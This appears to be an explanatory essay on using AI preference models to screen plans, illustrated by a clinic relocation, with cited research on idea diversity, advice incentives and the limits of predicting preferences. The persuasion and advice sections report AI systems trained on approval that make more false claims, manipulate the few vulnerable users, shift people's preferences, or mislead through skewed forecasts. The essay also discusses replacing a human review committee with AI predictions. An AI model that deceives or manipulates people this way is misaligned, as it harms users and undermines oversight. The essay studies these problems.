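Models do not inevitably narrow the range of alternatives. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models' outputs are too varied for their task, and that further training on examples can raise or lower variety towards a target. The paper also cites evidence that people comparing equally correct answers tend to favour the more conventional one. A preference model that predicts those people's choices perfectly will also score conventional answers higher. This is a reason to use its scores to reject failures, but not to choose among unusual plans.

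### Searching for unusual combinations

In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) built a four-step system that looks for research ideas that make sense but that researchers are unlikely to propose.

1. A language model breaks 16,068 papers about language models into short statements of method. A clustering program groups these into 273 recurring building blocks, which the researchers call idea atoms.
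2. A small model learns which atoms tend to appear together in papers. Its score for a new combination is the combination's coherence.
3. Another model learns from authors' past work which combinations a group of existing researchers would be well placed to propose. A combination close to several authors' work has high availability.
4. The system ranks all 3.35 million sets of three atoms by (1 − w) × coherence − w × availability, with both scores in standard deviations. It keeps the top 300, and a language model writes each one up as a short proposal.

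With w = 0.7, 51% of the sampler's 300 ideas shared at least two atoms with another idea on the list. The figure was 96% when Claude Opus 4.7 chose combinations in 300 separate requests, and 82% when it chose all 300 in a single request. On a broader measure, the separate requests produced the equivalent of 57 distinct ideas, the single request 198, and the sampler 225. The manager can get much of the sampler's variety by asking for all her plans at once.

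The added variety did not seem to lower quality. Ten people with postgraduate degrees rated one idea from each method. The sampler and Claude both averaged 4.03, and random combinations averaged 3.75. With only ten ratings per method, these differences could be due to chance. The same model wrote up every combination, which may have helped even the random ones sound sensible.

Artiles and colleagues also trained a version on papers from before 2025 and checked whether its 10,000 top-ranked combinations, out of 1.14 million, appeared in 2025 papers. Ranking by coherence alone found 762 of the 2,424 combinations in those papers, about 36 times as many as expected by chance. Only 29 of these had not appeared in an earlier paper, compared with 12 expected by chance. The number of new combinations rose to 40 with w = 0.4 but fell to 16, barely above chance, with w = 0.6. The researchers used w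 = 0.7 to generate their ideas. They suggest that less available ideas may take longer than a year to appear, but so far the evidence that the system anticipates real research supports a lower w than the one they recommend.

Later refinement can make the ideas less varied. An automated research program developed ten ideas from each method into reports. Two of Claude's ten ideas concerned interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, but eight of its ten finished reports did, compared with none of the sampler's. Two of the authors co-founded a company that develops research-discovery tools, so an independent test would be useful.

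A combination may also be rare because people have good reason to avoid it. Artiles and colleagues warn that their availability score cannot distinguish ideas that a field has overlooked from ideas it rejects on ethical or safety grounds. The plan to cancel the appointments of patients who won't complain is coherent, but few managers would propose it. A generator that looks for unusual plans therefore needs screening more than an ordinary one. The manager could list thirty building blocks for a move, such as evening opening, home visits or a hired mobile unit. These make 4,060 possible sets of three, and a preference model could discard the worst before she reads any.

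### Effects on people's own ideas

Working with an AI system doesn't necessarily lead people to better ideas. In *Beyond Better Ideas* (Chen, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026), 35 student teams wrote one-page research proposals, with or without AI as a collaborator, and revised them a week later. Human reviewers rated the AI-assisted proposals 0.04 points higher overall on a five-point scale, with a margin of error of about 0.35. The assisted proposals scored 0.19 higher for novelty and 0.22 lower for feasibility, but these differences could also be due to chance.

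Revision had a clearer effect, raising the average score by 0.18 points across all teams. Teams without AI gained at least as much from revising as teams with AI. But assisted and unassisted teams worked on the same research question in only one of 20 cases, so differences between the questions may have hidden an effect of AI or produced a false one.

The study rated proposals one by one and did not measure how varied they were as a group. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which AI assistance made people's work less varied as a group. In one, readers rated AI-assisted stories as more creative than stories people wrote alone, but the AI-assisted stories were more alike. In another, ideas that people generated with ChatGPT were more alike than ideas from people who brainstormed without it.

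It seems to matter whether people come up with their own ideas before or after they see a model's. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), people wrote metaphors alone, with ideas from an AI system, or with an AI system polishing their own ideas. The writers who received AI ideas produced the least varied collection, while polishing left variety almost unchanged. The clinic's staff should therefore write down their own ideas for the move before they see the model's. A receptionist may know that the pharmacy next door has a spare cold room, which no model could work out from the floor plans.

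### Suggestions that people can evaluate

A suggestion is useless if nobody can tell whether it is good. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, studied an assistant that suggests changes to a person's current plan, where the person accepts or rejects each one. In their model, people are more likely to reject a change that departs further from what they already have, because it is harder to evaluate:

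P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (gain − c × d²)))

Here, gain is how much better the person would find the new plan, d is the new plan's distance from the current one, c is how hard the person finds it to evaluate changes, and k is how decisively they respond. If the gain equals c × d², they accept half the time.

Zhu and colleagues simulated people moving through a network of possible plans. The first two steps suited everyone. The path then split into four branches of four steps each, and each simulated person wanted to reach the end of one branch. The assistant could make five proposals but did not know which branch the person wanted. The right end was six steps from the start, and reaching it brought a gain of 9.5. With c = 0.3, proposing it immediately carried a penalty of 0.3 × 6² = 10.8, so the person would probably reject the best possible plan. From the split, the same end was four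 steps away, with a gain of 8 and a penalty of 0.3 × 4² = 4.8, so the person would probably accept.

| Way of choosing proposals | Reached the preferred plan |
|---|---|
| Highest predicted value | 0% |
| Highest predicted value within a distance limit | 0% |
| Random | 9.5% |
| Best immediate result, using an average person's limits | 20% |
| Best immediate result, learning this person's limits | 21.5% |
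| Looking two proposals ahead and learning from the replies | 51.5% |
| Looking two proposals ahead, already knowing the person | 99% |

The assistant that offered the highest predicted value did worse than random choice mainly because it had no reason to go past the split, rather than because people found its proposals hard to evaluate. Until the assistant knows which branch a person wants, each step along a branch has a one-in-four chance of gaining 2 and a three-in-four chance of losing 3, so the expected value is highest at the split. Its average result of 1.29 was close to the split's value of 1.5. The increase from 21.5% to 51.5% is better evidence for the method, because both assistants in that comparison took the person's limits into account and only one planned around what the replies would reveal.

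A second simulation isolated that difference. An assistant that considered how a reply would change its beliefs succeeded 81.5% of the time, compared with 55.5% for one that looked equally far ahead but didn't consider this. The better assistant always began with a modest proposal to test what the person wanted, while the other always proposed a final plan immediately.

Rejections can be informative. A person's limits barely affect the reply to a very small change, and people almost always reject a very large one, so neither reply reveals much about what they can evaluate. Zhu and colleagues proved that, in their model, the most informative proposal is always one that the person is more likely to reject than accept. In the example they plot, the person would accept it only about one time in six. In the simulation, a rejection only uses up a turn, but a real manager might stop reading after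 several such proposals.

When evaluation was easier, at c = 0.18, the method had no advantage over the better of the two assistants that chose the best immediate result. The simulated people also behaved exactly as the assistant's model assumed. Real people often adopt only part of a suggestion. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), an experiment on pension investments, found that participants moved only part of the way towards the portfolio an AI system recommended. A manager who rejects a ten-page plan may still take its idea of using the pharmacy's cold room, so it makes sense to present suggestions as separate changes to a plan she already knows.

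### Advice without a reward for persuasion

An assistant that needs its suggestions accepted has an incentive to make them look better than they are. In 2019, Drexler proposed removing this incentive by optimizing advice for how well it would work if the client accepted it. Suppose a plan is worth 10 to the clinic and the manager's fallback is worth 4. An honest description gives the plan a 50% chance of acceptance, and an exaggerated one gives it 90%. An assistant rewarded for the final outcome expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7 from honesty and 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4 from exaggeration. An assistant rewarded for how well the plan would work if accepted expects 10 in both cases, so it gains nothing by exaggerating.

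Drexler adds that competition need not force people to hand strategic decisions to machines, because a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. Strategic choices usually leave people time to consider those options, and even a leader in a hurry could choose among them by instinct.

Zhu and colleagues' assistant is rewarded for the final result, so it has the incentive that Drexler wants to remove. The incentive does no harm in their simulation because the assistant only chooses which plan to propose and does not control how it is described. If it also wrote the description, it would gain by making a complicated plan look simple. It is safer for the manager to set the limits herself, such as one page and no more than three changes to the current plan, and for the assistant to find the most valuable plan within them.

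Drexler's argument also requires acceptance to be unrelated to how the plan will turn out. Suppose a plan is worth 10 if the staff support it and nothing if they don't, and half of clinics have supportive staff. The average result would be 5 if every manager accepted the plan, but 10 if only managers with supportive staff did. An adviser trained on the results of accepted advice would therefore gain by discouraging doubtful managers. To avoid this, developers would have to reward it for how the plan would turn out in any clinic, including those that reject it, where nobody observes the result.

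Rewarding honest forecasts can also give an adviser a reason to steer the client towards a worse action that is easier to predict. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) gives an example with two actions, one with a 50% chance of success and the other with 25%. The client takes whichever has the higher forecast, and the adviser's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what then happened. If the adviser is honest, the client takes the better action and the adviser's expected score is log 0.5, or −0.69. If it falsely gives that action a 20% chance, the client takes the worse one, and the adviser's expected score is higher, at 0.25 × log 0.25 + 0.75 × log 0.75, or −0.56.

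Researchers have found several ways round this, each with a drawback. According to *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, an adviser has a strict incentive to forecast every option honestly only if the client chooses at random and gives each option some chance of being picked. The clinic would then have to risk closing in flu season. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, show that giving the adviser a share of the client's benefit produces honest recommendations. But their client always follows the recommendation, so the adviser never has to persuade them, and someone has to put a number on the benefit. Drexler wanted advisers to offer sets of options because people often can't quantify benefits in this way.

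Hudson's own solution is to use two advisers and reward each according to the difference between its accuracy and the other's. Both forecasts concern whichever action the client takes, so neither adviser gains by steering her towards a predictable one. Hudson proves that the client then takes the best action in equilibrium, but the main proof assumes that both advisers know the true probabilities. If two language models shared the same error, the scheme would give neither an incentive to correct it.

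An adviser can also influence people without being rewarded for it. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) trained a simulated recommender so that it had no incentive to change users' preferences. The users' preferences still drifted, though more slowly, and even random recommendations caused some drift.

### Competition for approval

Drexler warned that his proposal may lose in the market. If developers compete and customers choose the most appealing advice, the most successful systems may be the most persuasive ones. Persuasion can greatly increase sales. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants choosing among five books picked a sponsored one 22.4% of the time when it appeared in ordinary search results and 61.1% of the time when a chatbot tried to persuade them.

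In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models to win over an audience, using the choices of simulated customers, voters and social media users. The share of sales pitches with false claims about the product rose from 0.9% to as much as 1.4% for one model, and from 2.3% to as much as 2.6% for the other. False information in social media posts rose from 1.7% to 4.8% for the first model but fell from 7.8% to 5.5% for the second. Harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm.

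These results support Drexler's warning, although most of the pitches remained accurate. Real people preferred the sales pitches the second model wrote after training to its earlier ones in 56% of 925 comparisons. False claims rose by only 0.3 percentage points, so most of the added appeal must have come from something else. Competition can evidently improve honest persuasion as well as reward lies, and a customer who sees only the pitch has little chance of telling which happened.

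The harm may also fall on only a few people. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) describes models trained on approval from simulated users, of whom as few as 2% were open to manipulation. The models learned to identify and manipulate those users while treating the rest properly. A developer who looked only at average satisfaction, or tested the system on a handful of typical managers, would probably miss this.

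## Why do researchers doubt that preferences can be predicted in all circumstances?

In several prominent reviews of AI safety research, researchers doubt that any model could learn what people want well enough to be relied on everywhere. Some of their reasons are limits on prediction. Others concern what the clinic manager could learn from a correct prediction, since people sometimes choose things they do not want, and sometimes have no preference until someone asks.

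### Who holds this view

The best-known statements of this doubt come from a series of international reviews led by computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. According to the first, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), researchers "do not know how to specify abstract human preferences and values" in a form that could train general-purpose AI, and it is unclear whether anyone could. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), repeats this and adds that it is probably impossible to list every real-world situation in which a system would need testing. An update later that year, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), states that developers still cannot specify behaviour precisely enough for models to be reliable across real uses.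 In the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call positive human feedback "a flawed proxy for beneficial behaviour" and note that a system can fail in unfamiliar contexts even after training on perfect feedback.

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides the problems with this kind of training into those that better practice could fix and those that would require a different method. The second group includes two problems with learned preferences: even one person's values are difficult to represent with a reward function, and preference models tend to generalise badly even from correctly labelled data. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also describes aligning a system with a single person as fundamentally difficult, because preferences are complex,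 depend on context, change over time and sometimes contradict each other.

Drexler's doubts are narrower. He thinks approval criteria may be "intractable for tasks that might have broad effects on human affairs", but he also argues that concrete models of what people find acceptable could substantially reduce some of the classic dangers, such as a system carrying out a request in a literal but disastrous way.

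No survey seems to have measured how many researchers hold any of these views. The international reviews don't settle this either, since Bengio and colleagues state that theirs does not necessarily represent any individual contributor's views. The sources also overlap, because Stephen Casper, the lead author of the 2023 paper, is in the writing group of the 2026 review, and the Singapore document cites his work on this point. Their agreement is weaker evidence than if four separate groups had reached the same conclusion.

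Most of these statements are also weaker than the claim that prediction is impossible. A model may be able to predict a preference that no one knows how to specify, just as most people can tell a good joke from a bad one without being able to define either.

### Choices do not separate wishes from mistakes

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) identifies two strong assumptions behind training on human feedback. The people giving feedback must recognise good performance, and the preference model must represent those people faithfully. Measuring the model's accuracy on held-out data tests only the second assumption.

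Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) showed in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* that people's preferences can't be inferred from their behaviour alone. Any behaviour depends on both what a person wants and how they turn wants into actions, and many different combinations of the two produce the same behaviour. This is a problem for researchers who hope a system could work out from behaviour what people really want. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes a well-known version of this approach, in which the system starts out uncertain about people's preferences and treats human behaviour as the ultimate source of information about them.

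The usual formula for preference models makes this easy to see. Let the gap be how much more a nurse wants the gradual move than the single-night move, and let β be how closely her choices follow her wishes. Then

P(she picks the gradual move) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × gap))

Here are two explanations of the same nurse:

- β = 1 and gap = 1: she wants the gradual move and usually picks what she wants.
- β = −1 and gap = −1: she wants the single-night move and usually picks what she does not want.

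Both explanations give 73%, and no number of further choices between the two plans would show which is right. The second is absurd, but a computer program must be given some reason to reject it. Favoring the simpler explanation isn't enough, because the two differ by only two minus signs. Armstrong and Mindermann proved a general version of this point. They also argued that the true explanation may be more complicated than the absurd ones, since it has to describe a person's particular biases.

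A more plausible pair causes more trouble in practice. A careful nurse with a mild preference (β = 2, gap = 0.5) and a careless nurse with a strong one (β = 0.5, gap = 2) also both pick the gradual move 73% of the time. The manager can't tell from their choices between these two plans how upset each nurse would be to lose.

A model can still predict choices, because all of these explanations predict the same ones. The ambiguity matters when the manager wants to correct for mistakes. The staff who read the goods-lift plan like it, perhaps because they don't know the lift may be too weak, or perhaps because they know and accept the risk. She can add the one-in-five risk to the description and see whether they change their minds. If they do, she will naturally treat the second choice as the better guide to what they want, but this relies on an assumption about how people work that she can't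 infer from the choices alone.

Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and conclude that any system that infers preferences needs some. People rely on them all the time, for example when they take regret as a sign of an earlier mistake. Christiano and colleagues made a small one when they assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time. For a clinic move, nobody is likely to dispute that informed choices are better than uninformed ones. Agreeing on such assumptions is harder when judging whether a person who changed religion, or gave up a career for a cause, made a mistake.

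### Situations missing from the training data

No set of comparisons can include every plan that people will have to judge. Bengio and colleagues give the example of chatbots, which are more likely to take harmful actions in languages that are rare in their training data. A preference model could have a similar weakness, so a clinic whose patients comment in Welsh should test its model on Welsh comments. Developers can test many combinations of task, user and language, as the *International AI Safety Report* suggests, but they can only test the combinations they think of.

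A low average error does not guarantee that a preference model is reliable. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that if the average error on a given source of data is low enough, a system that optimises the learned scores will do nearly as well as possible. But they also proved that for any fixed average error above zero, there are realistic sources of data for which the system can do very badly.

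To see how both can be true, suppose one relocation plan in 1,000 in the training data moves the clinic into shipping containers. A preference model could overrate those plans by 20 points, score every other plan perfectly, and have an average error of only 0.02. A planning system that searched for the highest score would propose shipping containers every time. Even an average error of 0.002 would not prevent this if container plans made up only one in 10,000. But if every kind of plan makes up at least one in 1,000 of the data, an average error of 0.001 limits the average error for any one kind to 1 point.

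So the guarantee depends on how rare the rarest relevant case is, which developers usually don't know. Training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, but Fluri and colleagues found that similar failures remain possible with this penalty.

Their bad cases come from searching for high scores. A screen searches much less, and its more serious error is underrating good plans. A model that underrates container plans by 20 points will discard them all, even if containers are the best answer for this clinic. Letting the model abstain would help if it could detect that such a plan is unfamiliar.

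How often a plan is truly unfamiliar is an empirical question. A model does not need to have seen a situation before if that situation resembles others in the ways that matter to people. *A Foundation Model to Predict and Capture Human Cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model trained on more than ten million choices that over 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. In almost every experiment, it predicted the choices of people left out of its training data better than specialised psychological models did. It also predicted well when researchers changed the story around a task or the task's structure. These were all laboratory tasks, so a clinic in shipping containers might still be too different for such a model to predict what people would prefer.

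### Preferences that people form as they choose

People may also have no fixed preference for a model to find. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) offered people pairs of bets, one with a high chance of a small win and the other with a lower chance of a larger win. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one, and nearly three-quarters of the participants did this every time they chose the safer bet. Psychologists have since found many other cases in which the form of a question changes the answer. They describe such preferences as constructed, meaning that people work them out on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

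The reversal is highly predictable, even though people often take it as evidence that preferences are unpredictable. A model trained on both kinds of answer could learn that people choose the safer bet but pay more for the riskier one. Its predictions still could not show which bet people really prefer. If the clinic's staff choose the gradual move when comparing plans but assign more money to the single-night move when dividing a budget, the manager has two correct predictions and has to decide which one should count.

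*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) raises the philosophical objection that some values may be incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures them. A standard test is to make one option slightly better and see whether that settles the choice. The manager can't decide between the gradual move, which is kinder to patients, and borrowing rooms, which is easier on the staff. If she were merely indifferent, a £100 discount on the gradual move would settle the matter, but she is still undecided. No single score can represent this, because if the two plans had equal scores, any improvement to one would put it ahead.

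The mistake is harmless in screening. If the discount raises the gradual move's score by 0.1, the model predicts that people would choose it 52.5% of the time, and both plans stay on the list. Incommensurability causes harm when a system has to select a single plan, because the system then uses the score to settle a choice that the manager had not made.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes that AI systems follow standards suited to their social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, instead of trying to satisfy preferences. In the clinic, a system might reject any plan that leaves vaccines unrefrigerated, whatever the staff prefer. This works well for duties that people can state. Other standards, such as whether a plan is considerate enough or cheap enough, still require human judgment, and a model that applied them would have to predict that judgment.

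Besides these systematic effects, people's answers vary for no apparent reason. Someone who picks the gradual move on Monday may pick borrowed rooms on Friday. This randomness limits how accurately any model can predict choices, but developers often don't know how much of it there is. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most major papers on training from human feedback don't report how often two raters agreed. Asking the same rater the same question twice would measure the randomness more directly and cost little.

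### Preferences that change, and systems that change them

A prediction of someone's preferences can also go out of date. Vinding (2018), in *Is AI Alignment Possible?*, argues that a person's present preferences don't determine what they would want in the future, so even a perfect record of their brain would not be enough to predict it. He compares the task to working out which dishes you will like in twenty years, when some of the ingredients have yet to be invented. Similarly, our ancestors of ten million years ago had no view on space colonisation.

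He argues in part that the world contains far more detail than a brain can hold, so nobody can have a separate preference about every possible state of it. That is true, but a simple rule can give people preferences about cases they have never considered. For example, the 4,060 possible sets of three building blocks for a clinic move can be paired in more than eight million ways. A receptionist who wants as few missed appointments as possible, and the cheaper plan if there is a tie, has a preference about nearly every pair without having considered any of them. A model can learn such a rule from a small number of choices.

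Vinding's second argument, which is harder to answer, is that a small amount of new information can reverse a moral view. He gives his own case as an example: after reading a modest number of arguments, he moved from classical utilitarianism to a version that gives priority to reducing suffering. If a person would reach one conclusion after reading argument X first and the opposite one after reading Y first, there is no single fact about what they would think on reflection. A model could still predict the conclusion for each reading order, but someone would have to choose the order, and that choice would determine the answer.

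This seems a strong objection to a system that tries to work out humanity's considered view of the distant future, but it has little force against predicting whether patients will mind a three-week closure next spring. Vinding does not dismiss safety work. He thinks that rules based on people's rough, general preferences are the most anyone can hope to build into machines, and a screen uses rough preferences.

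Changes in preferences are more dangerous when the AI system causes them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) showed in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that training methods which treat preferences as fixed can reward a system for changing them, including in ways that people would not want. Suppose the staff currently rate the gradual move at 6 and the single-night move at 3. If a month of enthusiastic messages about the single-night move would raise its rating to 9, a system that aims for the highest rating at the end of the month will send them.

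Judging every plan by people's present preferences would remove that incentive, but it would also block changes that people later welcome. A nurse who doesn't want to learn the new booking system may be glad in a year that she had to. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining what a system should aim for when preferences can change. They found that each one either allowed some undesirable influence or was too cautious, and they suggest there may be no straightforward solution.

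The clinic avoids most of this problem because the move happens once and the staff judge the plans beforehand. An organisation that screens plans every month is more exposed to it. If its screen keeps passing conventional plans, the staff will get used to them and may come to find anything else strange. Their next round of comparisons will then favour conventional plans even more, and a preference model trained on those comparisons will look very accurate. One safeguard is to keep some of the original comparisons and a few rejected plans, and ask people about them again each year. If the answers change, the organisation will have a reason to investigate whether the screen caused it.

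### Formal limits on aligning with every value

Nayebi (2026) states this doubt mathematically in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*. He models alignment as a conversation between N agents, some human and some AI, about M objectives, such as helpfulness, honesty and privacy. Each agent has some private knowledge, and they exchange simple judgments, such as ratings, comparisons and safety warnings, until their estimates for every objective are close enough with high enough probability. The theorems set a minimum on how much communication this takes.

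If M or N is large, the minimum is too high for agreement to be practical, even when the agents cooperate fully, reason perfectly and have unlimited computing power. Nayebi starts with these ideal agents because a task that is impractical for them will be at least as hard for real ones. The worst case is when every situation needs its own objective, because nothing learned in one situation helps in another.

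The number of possible situations, D, matters even more for realistic agents, which have limited computing power and send noisy messages. For them, the work required can grow exponentially with D. D is often enormous. Thirty yes-or-no facts about a clinic move, such as whether the fridge has power or the lift is working, give about a billion situations. Nayebi concludes that aligning a system with all human values is intractable and that no reward function is safe from exploitation in every situation.

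Results of this kind show that some sets of preferences could not feasibly be learned, but human preferences may not be among them. People's views on the fridge probably don't depend on the colour of the waiting room, so a model does not have to learn about each combination separately. Nayebi relies on this sort of structure when he recommends choosing a small set of values for each setting and focusing on the situations that matter most for safety. If only three of the thirty facts can endanger a patient, the manager has eight combinations to check instead of a billion, and she could ask people about every one.

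The theorems also concern a guarantee across all objectives, so a preference model that is right about most plans most of the time does not contradict them.

### How well models predict particular people

These arguments leave room for good predictions in many ordinary cases. The best-known test of predictive accuracy is *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), which used models that are now old. The researchers interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, gave each transcript to a language model, and had the model answer a long social survey as the interviewee would. The participants took the survey twice, two weeks apart.

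The models matched people's answers about 69% of the time, while people matched their own earlier answers about 81% of the time. The study divides the first figure by the second to get its main result of 85%. Models given only basic facts such as age, sex and race scored 71% on the same scale, so the interviews improved accuracy, but much of it was possible without them.

The 81% is not quite a ceiling, however, for the same reason that a perfect judge can match experts more often than they match each other. For a question with any number of possible answers,

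chance of repeating an answer ≤ accuracy of a perfect predictor ≤ √(chance of repeating an answer)

With a repeat rate of 81%, a perfect predictor would be right 81% to 90% of the time. The models therefore achieved 76% to 85% of the highest possible accuracy. This assumes that people's views stayed the same over the two weeks and that they did not repeat their first answers from memory.

Later researchers built "digital twins", language models that imitate particular people using their earlier survey answers. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) collected answers to more than 500 questions from over 2,000 Americans. Twins built from some of these people's answers predicted their other answers with about 72% accuracy, compared with about 82% when the same people answered again. Park and colleagues found a similar result with a different group of people and a different way of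 collecting the information.

Results were much weaker in new studies. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities for Further Improvement* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compared people from the same panel with their digital twins on 164 outcomes across 19 new studies. The average correlation between a person's answer and the twin's was only about 0.2, and the twins' answers varied less than the people's.

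Random variation in people's answers can't explain a correlation that low. Even if people's answers on two occasions had a correlation of only 0.5, a perfect predictor could reach √0.5, or about 0.71. The earlier percentages looked better partly because they measured how often predictions were right, while the correlation measures only how well a model predicts differences between patients. If 70% of patients prefer the gradual move, a model that predicts the gradual move for everyone is right 70% of the time without predicting any of those differences.

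The manager mostly wants to know how her staff and patients will react to a plan as a group, so she may not need to predict each person's reaction. Peng and colleagues found that detailed personal information helped to predict how people differed from each other but did little to improve predictions of the average. Instead of interviewing forty nurses to build forty twins, she can therefore ask the nurses directly about a few plans.

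The twins were also more accurate for people who were better educated, richer and politically moderate. In a clinic, the patients they predict worst may therefore include many of those least likely to complain when a plan harms them. If the manager uses a model in place of patients, she should spend her limited time talking to that group.

### Could a model predict the committee?

Bridgers, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in a 2024 post that people will probably always have to confirm that AI systems are acting on human values. Values keep changing, and people are the source of information about them, so an AI system is unlikely to work out what people want in a completely new situation without asking. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues later found in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) that people and an AI system checked facts more accurately together than either did alone when the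 AI's confidence determined whose rating to use. This supports combining human and AI judgment, at least where there is a right answer.

A critic of the post took the opposite view, arguing that a committee reviewing a proposal is itself a physical system, which a sufficiently capable AI could predict like any other. Before an important decision, the AI could predict the committee's feedback on the proposal and use that prediction in place of a real review. If the prediction is accurate, the committee does not need to meet. The critic added that this might even be safer, because an AI can manipulate a real committee, while a prediction of what the committee would have said does not depend on anything the AI does to its members.

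The argument refutes the claim that human preferences are unpredictable in principle. A good enough model could predict people's preferences even in new situations, since it would be predicting how the committee reacts on first hearing about those situations. The argument also avoids some of the problem of constructed preferences. The committee may have no view until it meets, but a model could still predict what it would say at a particular meeting, with particular papers in front of it.

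However, the only way to check whether the predictions are accurate is to hold some real meetings. If the model correctly predicts all of the committee's decisions in 60 test cases, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 5%. The test also covers only the kinds of case that the committee has seen. Testing has to continue as members and their values change, so the committee would meet less often but could not stop meeting altogether.

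Replacing the committee with a prediction also doesn't remove the danger of manipulation. An AI system that searches thousands of proposals for one that the predicted committee approves may find one that would have misled the real committee. Even a perfect prediction wouldn't prevent this kind of over-optimization, because the real committee would have approved the misleading proposal too.

The critic, too, thought human answers need interpretation, because people answer differently depending on what they have read and how someone frames the question. The critic wanted AI systems to learn a notion of human values that holds up despite those inconsistencies. Predicting one committee's answers on one day would not provide that. A system could predict the answers of a thousand committees, each given different reading, and look for proposals nearly all of them accept, but someone would still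 have to choose the reading lists.

### Never perfectly, or not well enough?

Some researchers think safety does not require a complete account of human values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), a review of alignment papers, quotes a 2023 paper by Burns and colleagues under the phrase "No need to solve human values". They assumed that developers could align a very capable AI researcher well enough to avoid catastrophe without first settling the philosophical questions. This assumption could be wrong, but the arguments above do not refute it, because they are about precision or covering every case.

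No model will ever predict preferences perfectly, but this has few practical consequences, because neither will the clinic manager, her deputy or any committee she might appoint. Whether a model predicts well enough depends on the task and on what would happen without it. Suppose the manager has twenty plans and time to read five. If she picks five at random, there is a 25% chance that the best plan is among them. A mediocre preference model, whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 with true value, is often wrong, but if she reads the five plans it scores highest, the chance rises to about 60%.

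The comparison changes if the health authority uses the same model to help decide whether to close half the clinics in the region and treat their patients by video. The decision would be hard to reverse, and few people in the training data would have lived with anything like it. It would also change what patients expect from a doctor, so their approval in ten years would partly result from the decision itself. The problems of coverage, constructed preferences and influence all apply, and the authority can't test the model's accuracy on similar cases because there are hardly any. A predicted approval rate of 80% would be little more than an estimate of how people react today to a description of something they have never tried.

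## Why would perfect prediction still leave conflicting preferences unsettled?

Suppose a model could predict exactly how every patient and member of staff would rank the clinic's twenty plans. The manager would still have to decide whose ranking to follow where they differ. For example, patients who work during the day want evening appointments throughout the move, and the nurses want their evenings free. More accurate predictions would give her a more precise description of this conflict, but not a way to settle it.

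### Discarding plans without taking sides

She can discard a plan without favouring anyone if it is dominated, meaning that everyone concerned prefers the same available alternative. If patients, nurses and doctors would all rather have a one-day closure than a three-week closure, she can drop the three-week closure without giving anyone grounds to object. She needs only accurate predictions of each group's preferences to find the dominated plans.

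The number of plans she can drop this way shrinks quickly as the groups multiply. Suppose each group ranks 100 plans at random, independently of the others. With one group, only its favourite survives. With two groups, the plan that the first group ranks in place k survives only if the second group prefers it to all k − 1 plans above it, which has a chance of 1/k. The expected number of survivors is therefore

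1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 5.2

Bai, Devroye and colleagues (2005), in *Maxima in Hypercubes*, give a formula that covers any number of groups and produces these figures:

| Groups | Survivors out of 100 plans | Survivors out of 20 plans |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 5.2 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 14.3 | 7.3 |
| 4 | 27.9 | 11.0 |
| 5 | 43.9 | 14.2 |
| 10 | 93.8 | 19.7 |

Real groups don't rank plans at random. Nearly everyone dislikes reckless plans, so a real candidate set usually contains more dominated plans than the table suggests. But if two groups want exactly opposite things, no plan is dominated, no matter how many candidates there are.

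The predictions also have to be right for every group at once. If a model is right 90% of the time about each of five groups, and its errors are independent, it is right about all five only 59% of the time. Unanimity is also a strict condition. If 39 of the clinic's 40 nurses prefer one plan to another and the fortieth disagrees, the manager can still drop the unpopular plan, but she would be overruling the fortieth nurse.

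### How an inferior plan can change the winner

Suppose three plans remain. Plan A moves one department at a time. Plan B borrows rooms from the neighbouring practice. Plan C borrows the same rooms on slightly worse terms, so everyone prefers B to C. Of the people the manager asks, 60% rank the plans A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

A majority prefers plan A to each rival. Suppose she collects the same number of comparisons for every pair of plans and fits a single preference model to them, using the usual formula for turning score gaps into probabilities. The table shows how often each plan wins and the best-fitting scores, with A's score set to zero.

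| Plan | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

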